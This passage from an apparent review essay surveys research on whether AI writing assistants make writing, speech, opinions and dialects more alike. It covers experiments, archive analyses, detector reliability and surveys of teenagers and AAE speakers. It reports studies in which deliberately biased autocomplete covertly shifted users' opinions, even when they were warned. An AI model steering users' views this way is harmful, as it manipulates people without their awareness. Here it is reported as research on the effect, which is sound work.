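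The researchers also read the essays. An Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, setting off crackers and lighting earthen lamps (diyas). Another, who wrote with AI, mentioned fireworks and diyas along with lights, sweets, new clothes, presents and "happiness and warmth", much of which would suit Christmas equally well. The main thing missing was the religion. An unaided essay on biryani specified the Malabar style, with nutmeg in the recipe and date chutney on the side, while one written with AI praised "rich flavors and spices". These examples illustrate the kind of change, but they are weak evidence of how common it was, because the researchers picked them and different people wrote the essays in each pair.

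The subjects people chose changed much less. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI (12.5 per cent) and 5 of the 36 who wrote with it (13.9 per cent). That difference is negligible, even though GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first. Sushi appeared in three essays written with AI and none written without it. The share of Indians who wrote about an Indian public figure was 54 per cent without AI and 44 per cent with it, but chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small. Most participants seem to have kept their own subject and taken some wording from the assistant.

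### Earlier experiments, replications and a null result

Earlier experiments found that people who use the same model write more alike. Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays with or without InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *PersonaMail* that the model made different people's essays more alike in words and ideas. Doshi and Hauser gave story writers ideas from a model. According to Kosch and colleagues, the individual stories were better but resembled one another more.

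*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) did not find the effect among 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. In a supervised session, the students had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Students could use AI only in randomly chosen computer rooms. Similarity between essays on the same question was 0.788 without AI and 0.003 higher with it, a difference easily explained by chance.

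Students most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and only 29 per cent had it draft text. This is a better explanation for why the similarity score hardly moved than the one Contractor and Reyes suggest, which is that their open-ended questions left room for many good answers. Agarwal and colleagues found convergence even with "What is your favourite food?", which is more open still. All the students also had the same introductory article, so their essays would have covered much the same ground without AI. Embeddings may also have missed some convergence in style, since AI-detection software flagged an extra 22 per cent of the text in the AI group. The study shows that access to AI need not make essays more alike when people use it mainly to learn, which fits the small average effect that de Rooij and Biskjaer found across 19 studies.

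People converge more when the model writes the whole text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version from the writer's notes, full paragraph or rating of the proposal. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23 per cent of the time and mostly made small changes. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases.

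About 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes. Ratings of the AI versions varied significantly less on 22 of them. One reason is that AI changed weaker writing more. For example, writers who had seemed unsure came across as much more confident with AI, while those who had already seemed confident barely changed. Readers also thought AI users were richer and better educated, and the odds that they took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high. If readers judged 20 in 100 writers to be non-native speakers without AI, they would judge only about six to be non-native speakers with AI. The average distortion was about half as large when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph.

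Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared revisions made by AI with those made by people. They took 86 essays that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised using experts' comments. They then had three models revise the original essays using the same comments. The students' revisions were mostly small and changed the essays in different ways. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. This suggests that revising in response to comments doesn't by itself explain the convergence.

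Using more than one assistant may reduce homogenisation. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had people write essays with no AI, with one general assistant such as Claude Opus 4.6, or with two assistants in different roles. AI improved the essays, and ideas stayed more diverse among people who worked with two assistants than among those who worked with one.

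Personalisation is another possible remedy. In a preliminary study for PersonaMail, an email assistant that saves a user's preferences, one participant told Yao and colleagues that models always begin with "I hope this message finds you well" and that they always replace it with a personal greeting. "Finds you well" was also among the most common email suggestions in Agarwal's experiment. In a test with 16 people, PersonaMail's drafts scored 5.81 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.31 for a standard chatbot's. But quality scores don't measure whether different people's emails stay different, and an assistant that learns each user's favourite greeting could still write the rest of the email the same way for everyone.

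### Whether suggestions change opinions

Researchers have deliberately biased AI assistants to test whether people merely borrow an assistant's phrases or also adopt its views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), people wrote about social media with a model that favoured one side. Both their texts and their answers in a later survey moved towards the model's position.

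Naaman's group followed this with two more experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and her co-authors published in Science Advances in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some of them with autocomplete from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the opinions of people who had the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. A third group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so the arguments explain only part of the effect.

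About 30 per cent of the autocomplete users in the first experiment accepted none of the suggestions, yet their opinions were also closer to the AI's. Scientific American reports the same pattern across all the topics. These people chose to reject the suggestions, so comparing them with the unaided writers is less reliable than comparing the randomly assigned groups.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while those who wrote unaided did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape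 views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who received AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

Warnings also failed in a follow-up by Röttger and colleagues with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends, for example, to make political opinions seem more extreme, but they edited the AI text no more often than other writers and were no less likely to prefer it. The researchers had more success when they had the model write several versions and used software to choose the one closest to the writer's own stance, which roughly halved the exaggeration. However, the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59 to 49 per cent, which gives companies little commercial reason to do the same.

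*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for how AI suggestions can influence people who accept only ideas they agree with. The assistant's suggestions determine which ideas they consider, and a writer busy judging the suggestions may never think of an argument they leave out. The paper does not claim to have proved this, and its evidence comes from an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side.

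The Science Advances results show that opinions can shift, but not that they become more alike. If everyone moves half a point towards the same position, the average changes but the differences between people remain. Opinions converge only if those who start furthest from the AI's position move the most, which the average shift doesn't measure. The AI in that study was also deliberately biased. Agarwal and colleagues used an ordinary model, and their participants filled in a survey of personal values after writing. But they report the survey only as a check that Indians and Americans differed, so it remains unclear whether a few minutes of Western suggestions change anyone's values.

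AI can also push the opinions that people express in different directions. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, it made writers seem about 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Abdulhai and colleagues found the opposite when 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who had AI write much of their text were neutral nearly 70 per cent more often, and those people were more likely to say that the essay was not in their own voice. The difference may come from what the writers gave the model, since Röttger's participants had to state their opinion first, while Abdulhai's could leave the choice of argument to it. But Abdulhai's study randomly assigned only access to AI, and participants chose how much to use it, so people with no strong view may have relied on it most.

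### After people stop using the tool

AI suggestions that change people's writing only while they use the tool can still narrow the public record, because the text remains. A lasting change in habit would also appear in what people write without the tool. Contractor and Reyes tested for this by bringing the students back about a week later to write a second essay on the same topic without AI. The AI detector had flagged 22 percentage points more text in the AI group's first essays, but the difference in the second essays was 0.7 points, well within chance. One session of access therefore did not teach students to write like ChatGPT. Similarity was again almost the same in both groups, but this result is less informative because similarity had not risen in the first essays.

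Some of what the AI group learned lasted. Their unaided second essays scored 0.24 standard deviations higher for quality than those of students who never had access to ChatGPT, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The benefit depended on how students had used ChatGPT. The small group who had it do the work handed in excellent first essays, but their second essays were no better than those of students without access.

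Other follow-ups also measure skill. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants with less education who had worked with AI did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations) on questions they answered without it immediately afterwards. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. A writer could become both more skilled and more conventional, and quality scores would show only the gain in skill.

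A tool that asks questions, rather than supplying text to copy, may leave writers with a habit of asking themselves similar questions. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes a tool that asks actors about their characters and leaves the writing to them. Their entries used more varied vocabulary with the tool than without it. After the researchers removed it, the actors reported that they often recalled its style of questioning or asked themselves similar questions, with an average of 4.87 on a seven-point scale. This is only the actors' own impression, and if everyone learned the same questions, their answers could still converge.

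Nobody knows yet how long the effect on opinions lasts. Naaman's group measured it shortly after people finished writing, and Dolan notes that it could fade over the following weeks or grow with repeated use.

### Adults in short sessions and children who are learning to write

The adults in these experiments already had their own way of writing. The Indian participants in Agarwal's study were 33 years old on average, and 85 per cent had a degree. When GPT-4o suggested a Western celebrity, they could keep typing until the name they wanted appeared. A child still learning to write letters may have no alternative in mind and may take the suggestion for the correct answer. An effect that is small and temporary in adults could therefore be larger and more lasting in children. It could also be smaller, because children hear their parents and classmates speak for years before they write with a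 machine, and may learn to ignore suggestions they see every day.

Short experiments cannot measure how an effect accumulates over thousands of texts. They also don't reproduce the conditions in which people usually write. Agarwal and colleagues paid participants two dollars for four texts that no boss or relative would read. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writers with more at stake may edit more carefully. Some online participants may not be people. Kumar and colleagues recruited 614 participants for a mathematics experiment, and only 315 passed their checks, probably in part because automated agents now complete such tasks.

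People whom AI has not influenced are also becoming harder to find. More than 80 per cent of Middlebury students used AI before the experiment, so Contractor and Reyes compared one more session with AI to one session without. Their detector flagged 6.6 per cent of the text as AI-written even in the group not allowed to use AI. They suggest that false alarms and rule-breaking may explain part of this, and that some students may now naturally write a little like a chatbot. If so, the comparison understates how much AI has already changed their writing.

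For children, ordinary schooling is a relevant comparison as well as unaided writing. Schools already teach standard grammar and set phrases, and teachers may correct pupils who write in a dialect. To measure the additional effect of AI, researchers would have to assign whole schools to different rules on its use, follow the pupils for years, and then compare how much unaided writing varies among the pupils in each group. Even then, many pupils in the schools without AI would use it at home.

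## Changes in published writing and recorded speech

Experiments show how an assistant changes a text while someone is using it, but not whether published writing and recorded speech have become less varied overall. To study that, researchers compare archives of stories, news reports, scientific papers and podcasts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People produced this material for their own purposes, so it is more realistic than essays written for a small fee in an experiment. But researchers didn't randomly assign people to use AI. New authors join a field, websites change their rules and styles drift even without AI, so less variety after 2022 doesn't by itself show that AI caused the change.

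### Stories, local news and computer science abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, includes one of the broadest comparisons of this kind. The researchers collected stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts, articles from Patch (a network of US local news sites), and abstracts of papers on computer vision and language processing. They scored the complexity of the writing in each text and calculated the variance of the scores for each month from January 2018. The variance is high if half of a month's stories are plain and half are ornate, and low if all of them are middling, even if the average is the same.

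Their statistical model separates the trend before ChatGPT from any sudden jump at its release and any change in the trend afterwards.

| Archive | Texts | Variance before release | Sudden change at release | Variance afterwards | Did AI use predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 80,238 | Falling | None detected | Fell faster | Yes |
| Stories | 318,490 | No clear trend | None detected | Fell | Yes |
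| Local news | 379,583 | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Fell | Not shown |

The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT was released. According to the model's estimates, their variance then fell nearly three times as fast, so a little over a third of the later decline would have happened if the old trend had continued. The stories are a clearer case, because their variance had no significant trend until ChatGPT appeared. The sudden drop in the local news results is odd, because few reporters can have adopted ChatGPT as soon as it came out. A change in how the sites worked would explain the drop at least as well as AI does.

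To connect the declines with AI, the researchers used detection software to estimate what share of each month's texts AI had written. They then tested whether the shares from earlier months helped predict the variance better than its own past values alone. This method, called a Granger test, does not show whether AI use caused the declines. AI use helped predict the variance of abstracts and stories but not of local news. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editors' standards may have protected the news articles.

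However, the test had little chance of finding an effect in local news, because that archive ended a year after ChatGPT's release and the model estimated about 40 coefficients from about 50 months of data. The model for the stories had nearly as many coefficients and only about 60 months of data, so its positive result is fragile too.

A second test avoids the problem of timing. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The finding that rewriting reduces the variance by 21 to 50 per cent comes from this test. In the main results, the variance fell significantly in ten of twelve combinations of model, archive and prompt, by as little as 18 per cent in one case. It rose by 23 per cent when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may reduce the variance more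 or less. The test also had a model rewrite every text in full, whereas many writers use no AI or accept only some of its changes.

### Clues about the author

The researchers also tested whether rewriting a text hides its writer's traits. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original wording of essays, social media posts, speeches from the US Congress and other texts whose writers' traits were known. They then tested the same classifiers on the rewritten versions. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The last column shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over guessing was lost after rewriting.

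| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

After rewriting, the classifiers' errors leaned in consistent directions, more often mistaking authors for older people, men and Democrats. Similarly, in the experiment by Röttger's team, AI versions made different writers seem more alike to readers.

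These losses may overstate how much information disappeared. The classifiers were trained only on unedited text, and classifiers often perform worse on text unlike their training data. One trained on rewritten texts might detect clues that survived. The researchers also report that rewriting weakened well-known links between words and traits, but some of the changes are tiny. Extraverts' greater use of pronouns, for example, counts as a lost link because the correlation fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant. Other links, such as the one between neuroticism and negative emotion words, barely changed.

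### How reliable AI-text detection is

Much of the evidence that AI caused these changes depends on software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The detector in the study by Sourati and colleagues, called Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a language model and labels very predictable texts as AI-written. In earlier benchmark tests, it caught more than 95 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of human ones. Even this low false-positive rate matters when AI texts are rare. If AI wrote 20 of 1,000 stories, the detector would catch about 19 of them and could wrongly flag nearly 10 of the other 980. People would then have written about a third of the flagged stories.

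Many writers use AI to edit a draft, but Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically tested the detector on texts that are partly human and partly AI-written. Also, if people began to write more conventionally for some other reason, their texts would become more predictable and the detector would flag more of them. The estimated AI share and the uniformity of style could then rise together without AI being the cause. This problem affects only the link between uniformity and AI use, since the variance is measured without a detector.

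Detectors can also miss real changes. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that several detectors showed no significant difference between the years before and after ChatGPT in more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. But counts of words that ChatGPT favours, such as "crucial" and "comprehensive", showed a clear rise in the abstracts and a weaker one in the talks. Kosch and colleagues add that OpenAI withdrew its own detector because of its low accuracy, and that detectors give false alarms for writing outside the dominant variety of a language. These false alarms make detectors poorly suited to studying how AI affects non-native writers.

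Liang and colleagues (2025) estimate what fraction of a whole collection of texts AI has modified, rather than judging each text. As a simplified example, suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of human abstracts and 5 per cent of AI-edited ones. If it now appears in 1.8 per cent of all abstracts, AI has edited about a fifth of them, because (1.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.2. The real method combines many words, and its estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share on collections that the researchers had mixed themselves. Kosch and colleagues report that the method gave an estimate of up to 22 per cent for computer science papers by late 2024.

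This method is better suited to archives, but it assumes that human writers still choose words as they did before ChatGPT. If people pick up the chatbot's vocabulary, the method will count some of their unaided writing as AI-edited. A high share of AI-edited text also does not prove convergence, which researchers have to measure separately.

### Native languages in academic English

A Japanese and an Italian scientist who both write fluent English may still favour different constructions. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano used such differences to measure convergence without detecting AI. They trained two models to guess from an abstract which of eight groups its authors belonged to: speakers of American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. If writers converge, the guesses should become less accurate.

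The researchers had to infer the authors' native languages. They kept a paper only if its key authors all came from the same country and a language model's guess from their names matched the country of their universities. They trained the models on 1,600 abstracts published between 1999 and 2021, and tested them on 1,200 computational linguistics abstracts, with 50 for each group in each of three periods. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

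| Model | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 72.8% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 71.8% | 62.8% | 59.0% |

For both models, only the first drop is statistically significant, so Utami and Sasano conclude that the convergence began before chatbots. They chose 2016 as the boundary in advance because neural machine translation became widely available then. The study therefore shows that the two periods differ, but not when the change began. More exposure to English-language media or a shift in research topics could also have contributed.

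The second drop does not show that chatbots made no difference. With 400 abstracts in each period, the difference between two accuracies has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points. Qwen3's accuracy dropped by 1.7 points, so the true change could be a drop of 8 points or a slight rise. The last period also covers only three years, and many of its authors may not have used a chatbot.

The results behind these averages also differed widely between groups. On the same kind of 0-to-1 score as in the table of traits, Qwen3's results for Japanese authors fell from 0.758 to 0.553 and then 0.462. For Chinese authors, they fell from 0.876 to 0.815, then recovered to 0.869. Gemma 3 recognised Chinese authors better in the last period than in the first. French authors also remained recognisable, with scores falling slightly for one model and rising for the other. Utami and Sasano suggest that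 Chinese researchers may rely on Chinese language models, which might standardise English differently, but they have no data on which tools the authors used. If they are right, several national AI industries could preserve some differences that a single one would remove.

European scientists used to write "the" and "a" more often than East Asian scientists did, but in the last period studied, their use fell towards the East Asian level. Imitating native speakers would not produce this change, so not all scientists are simply starting to write more like Americans. Utami and Sasano describe the change as a move towards a neutral style that language models tend to produce.

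When GPT-4o rewrote the test abstracts, Qwen3's accuracy on those from before 2016 fell from 73 to 48 per cent, far more than it had fallen between the periods. On the most recent abstracts, it fell from 63 to 43 per cent. Academic English therefore still has plenty of variety to lose if more authors have a model rewrite whole abstracts.

Larger studies do find convergence after 2022. *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science* (2025) covers 5.65 million articles published between 2021 and 2024. It reports that AI-assisted papers from countries where English is not the main language moved closer to American scientific English after ChatGPT's release. The effect was strongest for teams whose members all worked in one country whose language is very different from English. *Bridging Language Barriers* (2025), an analysis of more than a million abstracts, found that native and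 non-native speakers became more similar in how varied their vocabulary was.

These results are compatible with the small drop that Utami and Sasano found. A sample of millions can reveal shifts that 400 abstracts cannot, and the first of the two studies looked for the effect among AI-assisted papers rather than all papers. But authors rarely disclose their use of AI, so a study of that size probably has to infer it from the text. If the software used to do this recognises AI-assisted papers partly by their smooth standard English, the papers it flags will look close to American English whether or not AI changed them.

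Both papers present the convergence as a gain, because English has long given native speakers an advantage in science. Much of what disappears may also matter little to the writers. A Korean chemist probably doesn't lose part of Korean culture when a program corrects their use of "a" and "the". Removing a way of building an argument that Korean scientists prefer would be more of a cultural loss, but a classifier's accuracy doesn't show which kind of change has happened.

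### Forty-four years of papers from one conference

Kosch and colleagues' study of the full text of CHI papers from 1982 to 2026 helps date the change. Long words became more common from about 2021, but the first papers that ChatGPT could have affected were submitted in September 2023, for the 2024 conference. Flesch reading ease, a standard score that falls as words and sentences get longer, dropped 2.9 points between 1982 and 2020, then about another 14 by 2026.

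The style of CHI papers changed by an unusual amount after 2023. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish papers from 2021–2023 from those from 2024–2026 using only grammatical words such as "of", "this" and "while", which reveal almost nothing about a paper's topic. Given one paper from each period, the classifier could tell which was later about 86 per cent of the time. When they repeated the procedure with 2014 as the dividing year, the figure was 58 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. This shows that CHI authors changed together, but it doesn't show that they became more alike. If every author replaces "adaptation of the interface" with "interface adaptation", the average style changes while the differences between authors stay the same.

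To measure convergence, the researchers drew 25 papers from each year and calculated the share of four-word sequences that appeared in more than one of them. The share averaged 0.39 per cent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 per cent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 per cent in 2026. The rise was small, began too early for ChatGPT to have started it, and ended even though AI use had probably kept growing. It began in 2021, the same year the conference replaced its page limit with a word limit.

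An earlier version of the same measure had shown a false decline in shared phrasing in recent years. The cause was a copyright notice on the first page, which software had included in the text. The notice appeared in most of the sampled papers from 2020 but in hardly any from 2019. The decline disappeared when Kosch and colleagues removed the notices. Measures of sameness can therefore reflect changes in publishing rather than in writing, and large text archives are full of standard notices, templates and advertisements.

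### Chatbot vocabulary in speech

Yakura and colleagues studied podcasts because people in unscripted conversation have to produce their own words, whereas a paper can contain "delve" because its author pasted a chatbot's sentence. The 2026 version of their study covers 824,634 English-language episodes up to April 2026. Software kept only episodes with at least two speakers who took turns, and a classifier trained on human ratings removed those that sounded scripted.

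Speakers might have used "delve" more often even without ChatGPT. The researchers estimated how often with a method called synthetic control, which has five steps:

1. For each month, count the share of episodes in which someone says "delve".
2. Choose a pool of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.
3. Find the weighted mix of these words whose frequency followed that of "delve" most closely before ChatGPT's release.
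4. Track the same mix after the release and treat it as an estimate of how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT.
5. Repeat the procedure for words from the pool, as if ChatGPT had favoured them. If few of them show as large a gap as "delve", chance is an unlikely explanation.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than the estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. If the mix predicted the word in 100 episodes in some month, speakers used it in about 144. Later it fell below the estimate:

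| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all topics | +9% | −35% |

These figures are imprecise, and the fall in the sample of all topics could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 57 per cent. But CHI papers show the same reversal. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. The rise was almost as large in papers that never mention language models, so it did not come from authors quoting chatbots.

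Yakura and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. The press and social media had made "delve" a well-known sign of AI writing, so speakers may have started to avoid it. OpenAI also changed its models, and later versions used the word much less. Avoidance could explain why "delve" fell below its level before chatbots, since hearing the word less often from chatbots would have given speakers no reason to use it less than they originally did. Such avoidance would suggest that people resist chatbot style once they recognise it, but it would protect variety over generations only if sounding like a chatbot remained embarrassing.

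"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common in podcasts than the estimates predicted, perhaps because speakers did not notice these words and so did not avoid them. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more frequent in speech after its release, 13 of them clearly, and only two became clearly rarer. "Underscore" became about ten times as common in CHI papers between 2022 and 2026 but less common in podcasts, so its rise in the papers probably comes more from editing software than from a change in how researchers talk.

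Words that ChatGPT tends not to use did not become rarer in the podcasts. So far, speakers seem to have adopted some of the chatbot's vocabulary without giving up these words, which suggests that it has influenced their speech but not yet homogenised it.

The researchers also tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change which words people use. They had 496 people play a game in which a chatbot described pictures and the player had to find the right one. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms chosen at random, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 players noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

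Conversation with another person has a similar effect, as Yakura and colleagues point out, but friends and colleagues all have their own favourite words, while a few chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people. The experiment lasted a single session, so it did not measure how long people keep preferring "mug". The words were also interchangeable, and a speaker has much less reason to keep "cup" than a word that marks where she comes from.

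### Ideas and reading

The best archival evidence that content has converged comes from personal statements by 372,793 applicants to four US universities. In *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, Johnson, Duckworth and Green compared essays from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas varied less, both from sentence to sentence and from one applicant to another.

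But the US Supreme Court also ruled against race-conscious admissions in June 2023, which may have affected what applicants chose to write about. Johnson and colleagues therefore added three controlled experiments, in which using AI again made words more varied and ideas less varied. Personal statements are also an unusual genre, because applicants all try to impress the same kind of reader and many already had help from parents and tutors before chatbots were available.

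AI may lead people to draw on more varied sources even while it makes their writing more alike. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large preprint archives and found that researchers who used language models drew on more diverse earlier work. A scientist who asks a model for relevant papers may find some she would otherwise have missed. The result concerns scientific literature, which is well indexed and mostly in English, so it may not apply to the histories of small communities.

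### Dialect, history and belief

Of these studies, Utami and Sasano's comes closest to examining a dialect, because it includes British English. Gemma 3's score for British authors fell from 0.565 for papers up to 2015 to 0.235 for the most recent ones, and it labelled most of the British authors it missed as American. Qwen3 identified 56 per cent of the older British abstracts, but only 11 per cent after GPT-4o rewrote them. However, each score is based on only 50 abstracts. British English is also a standard variety with its own publishers and broadcasters, so changes to it in computer science papers are weak evidence of what happens to Nigerian Pidgin or AAE.

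Most of these archives were unlikely to show the loss of a dialect, because scientists and journalists have long written in a standard variety. Reddit stories and podcasts contain more dialect, but the researchers did not look for it. A complexity score cannot distinguish AAE from any other informal style. Yakura and colleagues deleted common words such as "is", words with apostrophes and words shorter than three letters from their transcripts. This makes sense for a study of "delve", but it removes "ain't" and habitual "be", and makes it impossible to tell where a speaker left out "is". The recordings still exist, so someone with transcription software that doesn't turn AAE into standard English could transcribe them again with the grammar intact and compare how the same hosts spoke before and after 2022.

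None of these studies tests whether published accounts of historical events have lost detail or come to favour one country's version. Old versions of Wikipedia articles, which Creanga's team compared for Bessarabia, would be a good source for such a test. The admissions essays are the nearest thing to evidence about belief, but they show what applicants were willing to tell a university rather than what they thought.

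## Surveys and case reports from young people and minority-language communities

Archives hold little of what teenagers write for school, and almost nothing in languages with few books or websites. Researchers can survey young people about how they use AI and dialect speakers about what they want from it. For the smallest languages, most of the evidence comes from journalists, volunteers and the speakers who run language projects.

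### How much young people use AI

In autumn 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans aged 13 to 17 about their use of AI chatbots. Almost two thirds used them, and about three in ten did so every day. Use was more common among Black and Hispanic teenagers (about seven in ten) than among white ones (just under six in ten). Black teenagers, who are the most likely to speak African American English at home, are therefore at least as exposed to chatbots as their classmates.

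In the same survey, a little over half of the teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, but only about one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with such help. Even this smaller group may not all depend on chatbots, since it could include pupils who ask a chatbot to check every piece of homework as well as pupils who hand in essays it wrote.

Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed about 1,000 undergraduates in December 2024 on how they used AI. Nearly nine in ten had used it for assessed work, compared with about half the year before, but fewer than one in five had put AI-written text straight into an assignment. The most common use was explaining concepts. This is reassuring about homogenisation, because Contractor and Reyes found no convergence among students who used ChatGPT mainly for explanations.

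Young people's questions to chatbots may matter more than the drafts they have chatbots write. Aeon's essay *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge* (2025) cites a large study of ChatGPT use in which about half the queries sought practical guidance or information. The study, by OpenAI and academic economists, also found that nearly half of adults' messages came from people under 26. Someone who asks for facts gets the model's selection of facts as well as its wording. One-sided accounts of history could therefore reach young people even if they all wrote their own essays.

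These surveys rely on self-reports, and teenagers may understate uses that their schools forbid. They also don't show what a young person can do without the tool. Measuring that requires an experiment like Contractor and Reyes's, in which participants wrote a second essay unaided.

### What AAE speakers want from a chatbot

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black American adults familiar with African American English (AAE). Their average age was 34, and 81 had attended college. The survey described several uses of AI, including work and personal assistants, a customer-service bot, an animated tutor, and autocomplete for emails and text messages. For each, participants chose whether the system should always use standard English, always use AAE, match the user automatically or offer a switch. They could also say they had no preference as long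 as it worked.

The most popular answers were standard English and the option to switch AAE on. People leaned towards standard English for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages. The choice for email is not entirely free, since employers and teachers have long penalised people for speaking AAE. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans want to decide for themselves when a model uses AAE. But the survey doesn't show how many of the people who approved of the switch would use it. Participants also had to be familiar with AAE, but they didn't have to speak it.

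The researchers also had 228 Black Americans judge models' attempts at AAE. Each saw the beginning of a real interview answer or tweet, followed by an ending from either the original speaker or a model, without knowing which. The table shows their average agreement with three statements about the ending, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Source of the ending | Contains AAE features | Sounds like a Black American | Mocks AAE |
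|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews: real speaker | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.88 |
| Interviews: GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 1.01 | −0.57 |
| Interviews: Llama 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.46 |
| Interviews: Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.85 | −0.74 |
| Tweets: real author | −0.57 | −0.30 | −0.79 |
| Tweets: GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.57 |
| Tweets: Llama 3 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Tweets: Mixtral | 0.66 | 0.37 | −0.20 |

The models' endings seemed more like AAE than the real ones did, although Dunlap and McCoy found that models use less AAE grammar than people do in interviews. Readers may notice respellings and catchphrases more easily than grammar, and real speakers often go several sentences without using any feature of AAE. The models were also given two to five samples of real AAE, which few users would provide. Without samples, all three models sometimes refused, ignored the instructions or strayed from the conversation.

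On average, readers did not find the models' text mocking, though Llama's tweets were a borderline exception. There were still some bad cases. For example, one reader strongly agreed that an ending by Mixtral, which included "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate", sounded like someone making fun of Black speech.

Speakers of a dialect may not want a chatbot to use it, even when the imitation is convincing. For *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) recruited university students who had grown up around African American English (AAE) and used it often. Three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) rewrote the chatbot's side of 100 conversations on subjects such as health and shopping in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve students rated the written versions. The standard English version scored best on every quality, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and suitability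 for the chatbot's role. The heavy versions, which averaged more than three respellings per turn, scored worst. Students also said that most of the models sounded like young men, although the intended character was a middle-aged woman.

With speech, however, eight students preferred a voice that software had modelled on a recording of an African American speaker to a standard American one. The African American voice did best when it read standard English, which the students found easier to communicate with, more like themselves and more appealing to use. A little African American English in the wording also made the chatbot seem warmer, but a lot of it again lowered the scores. The gains were modest, and the students judged recorded conversations rather than talking to the chatbot themselves.

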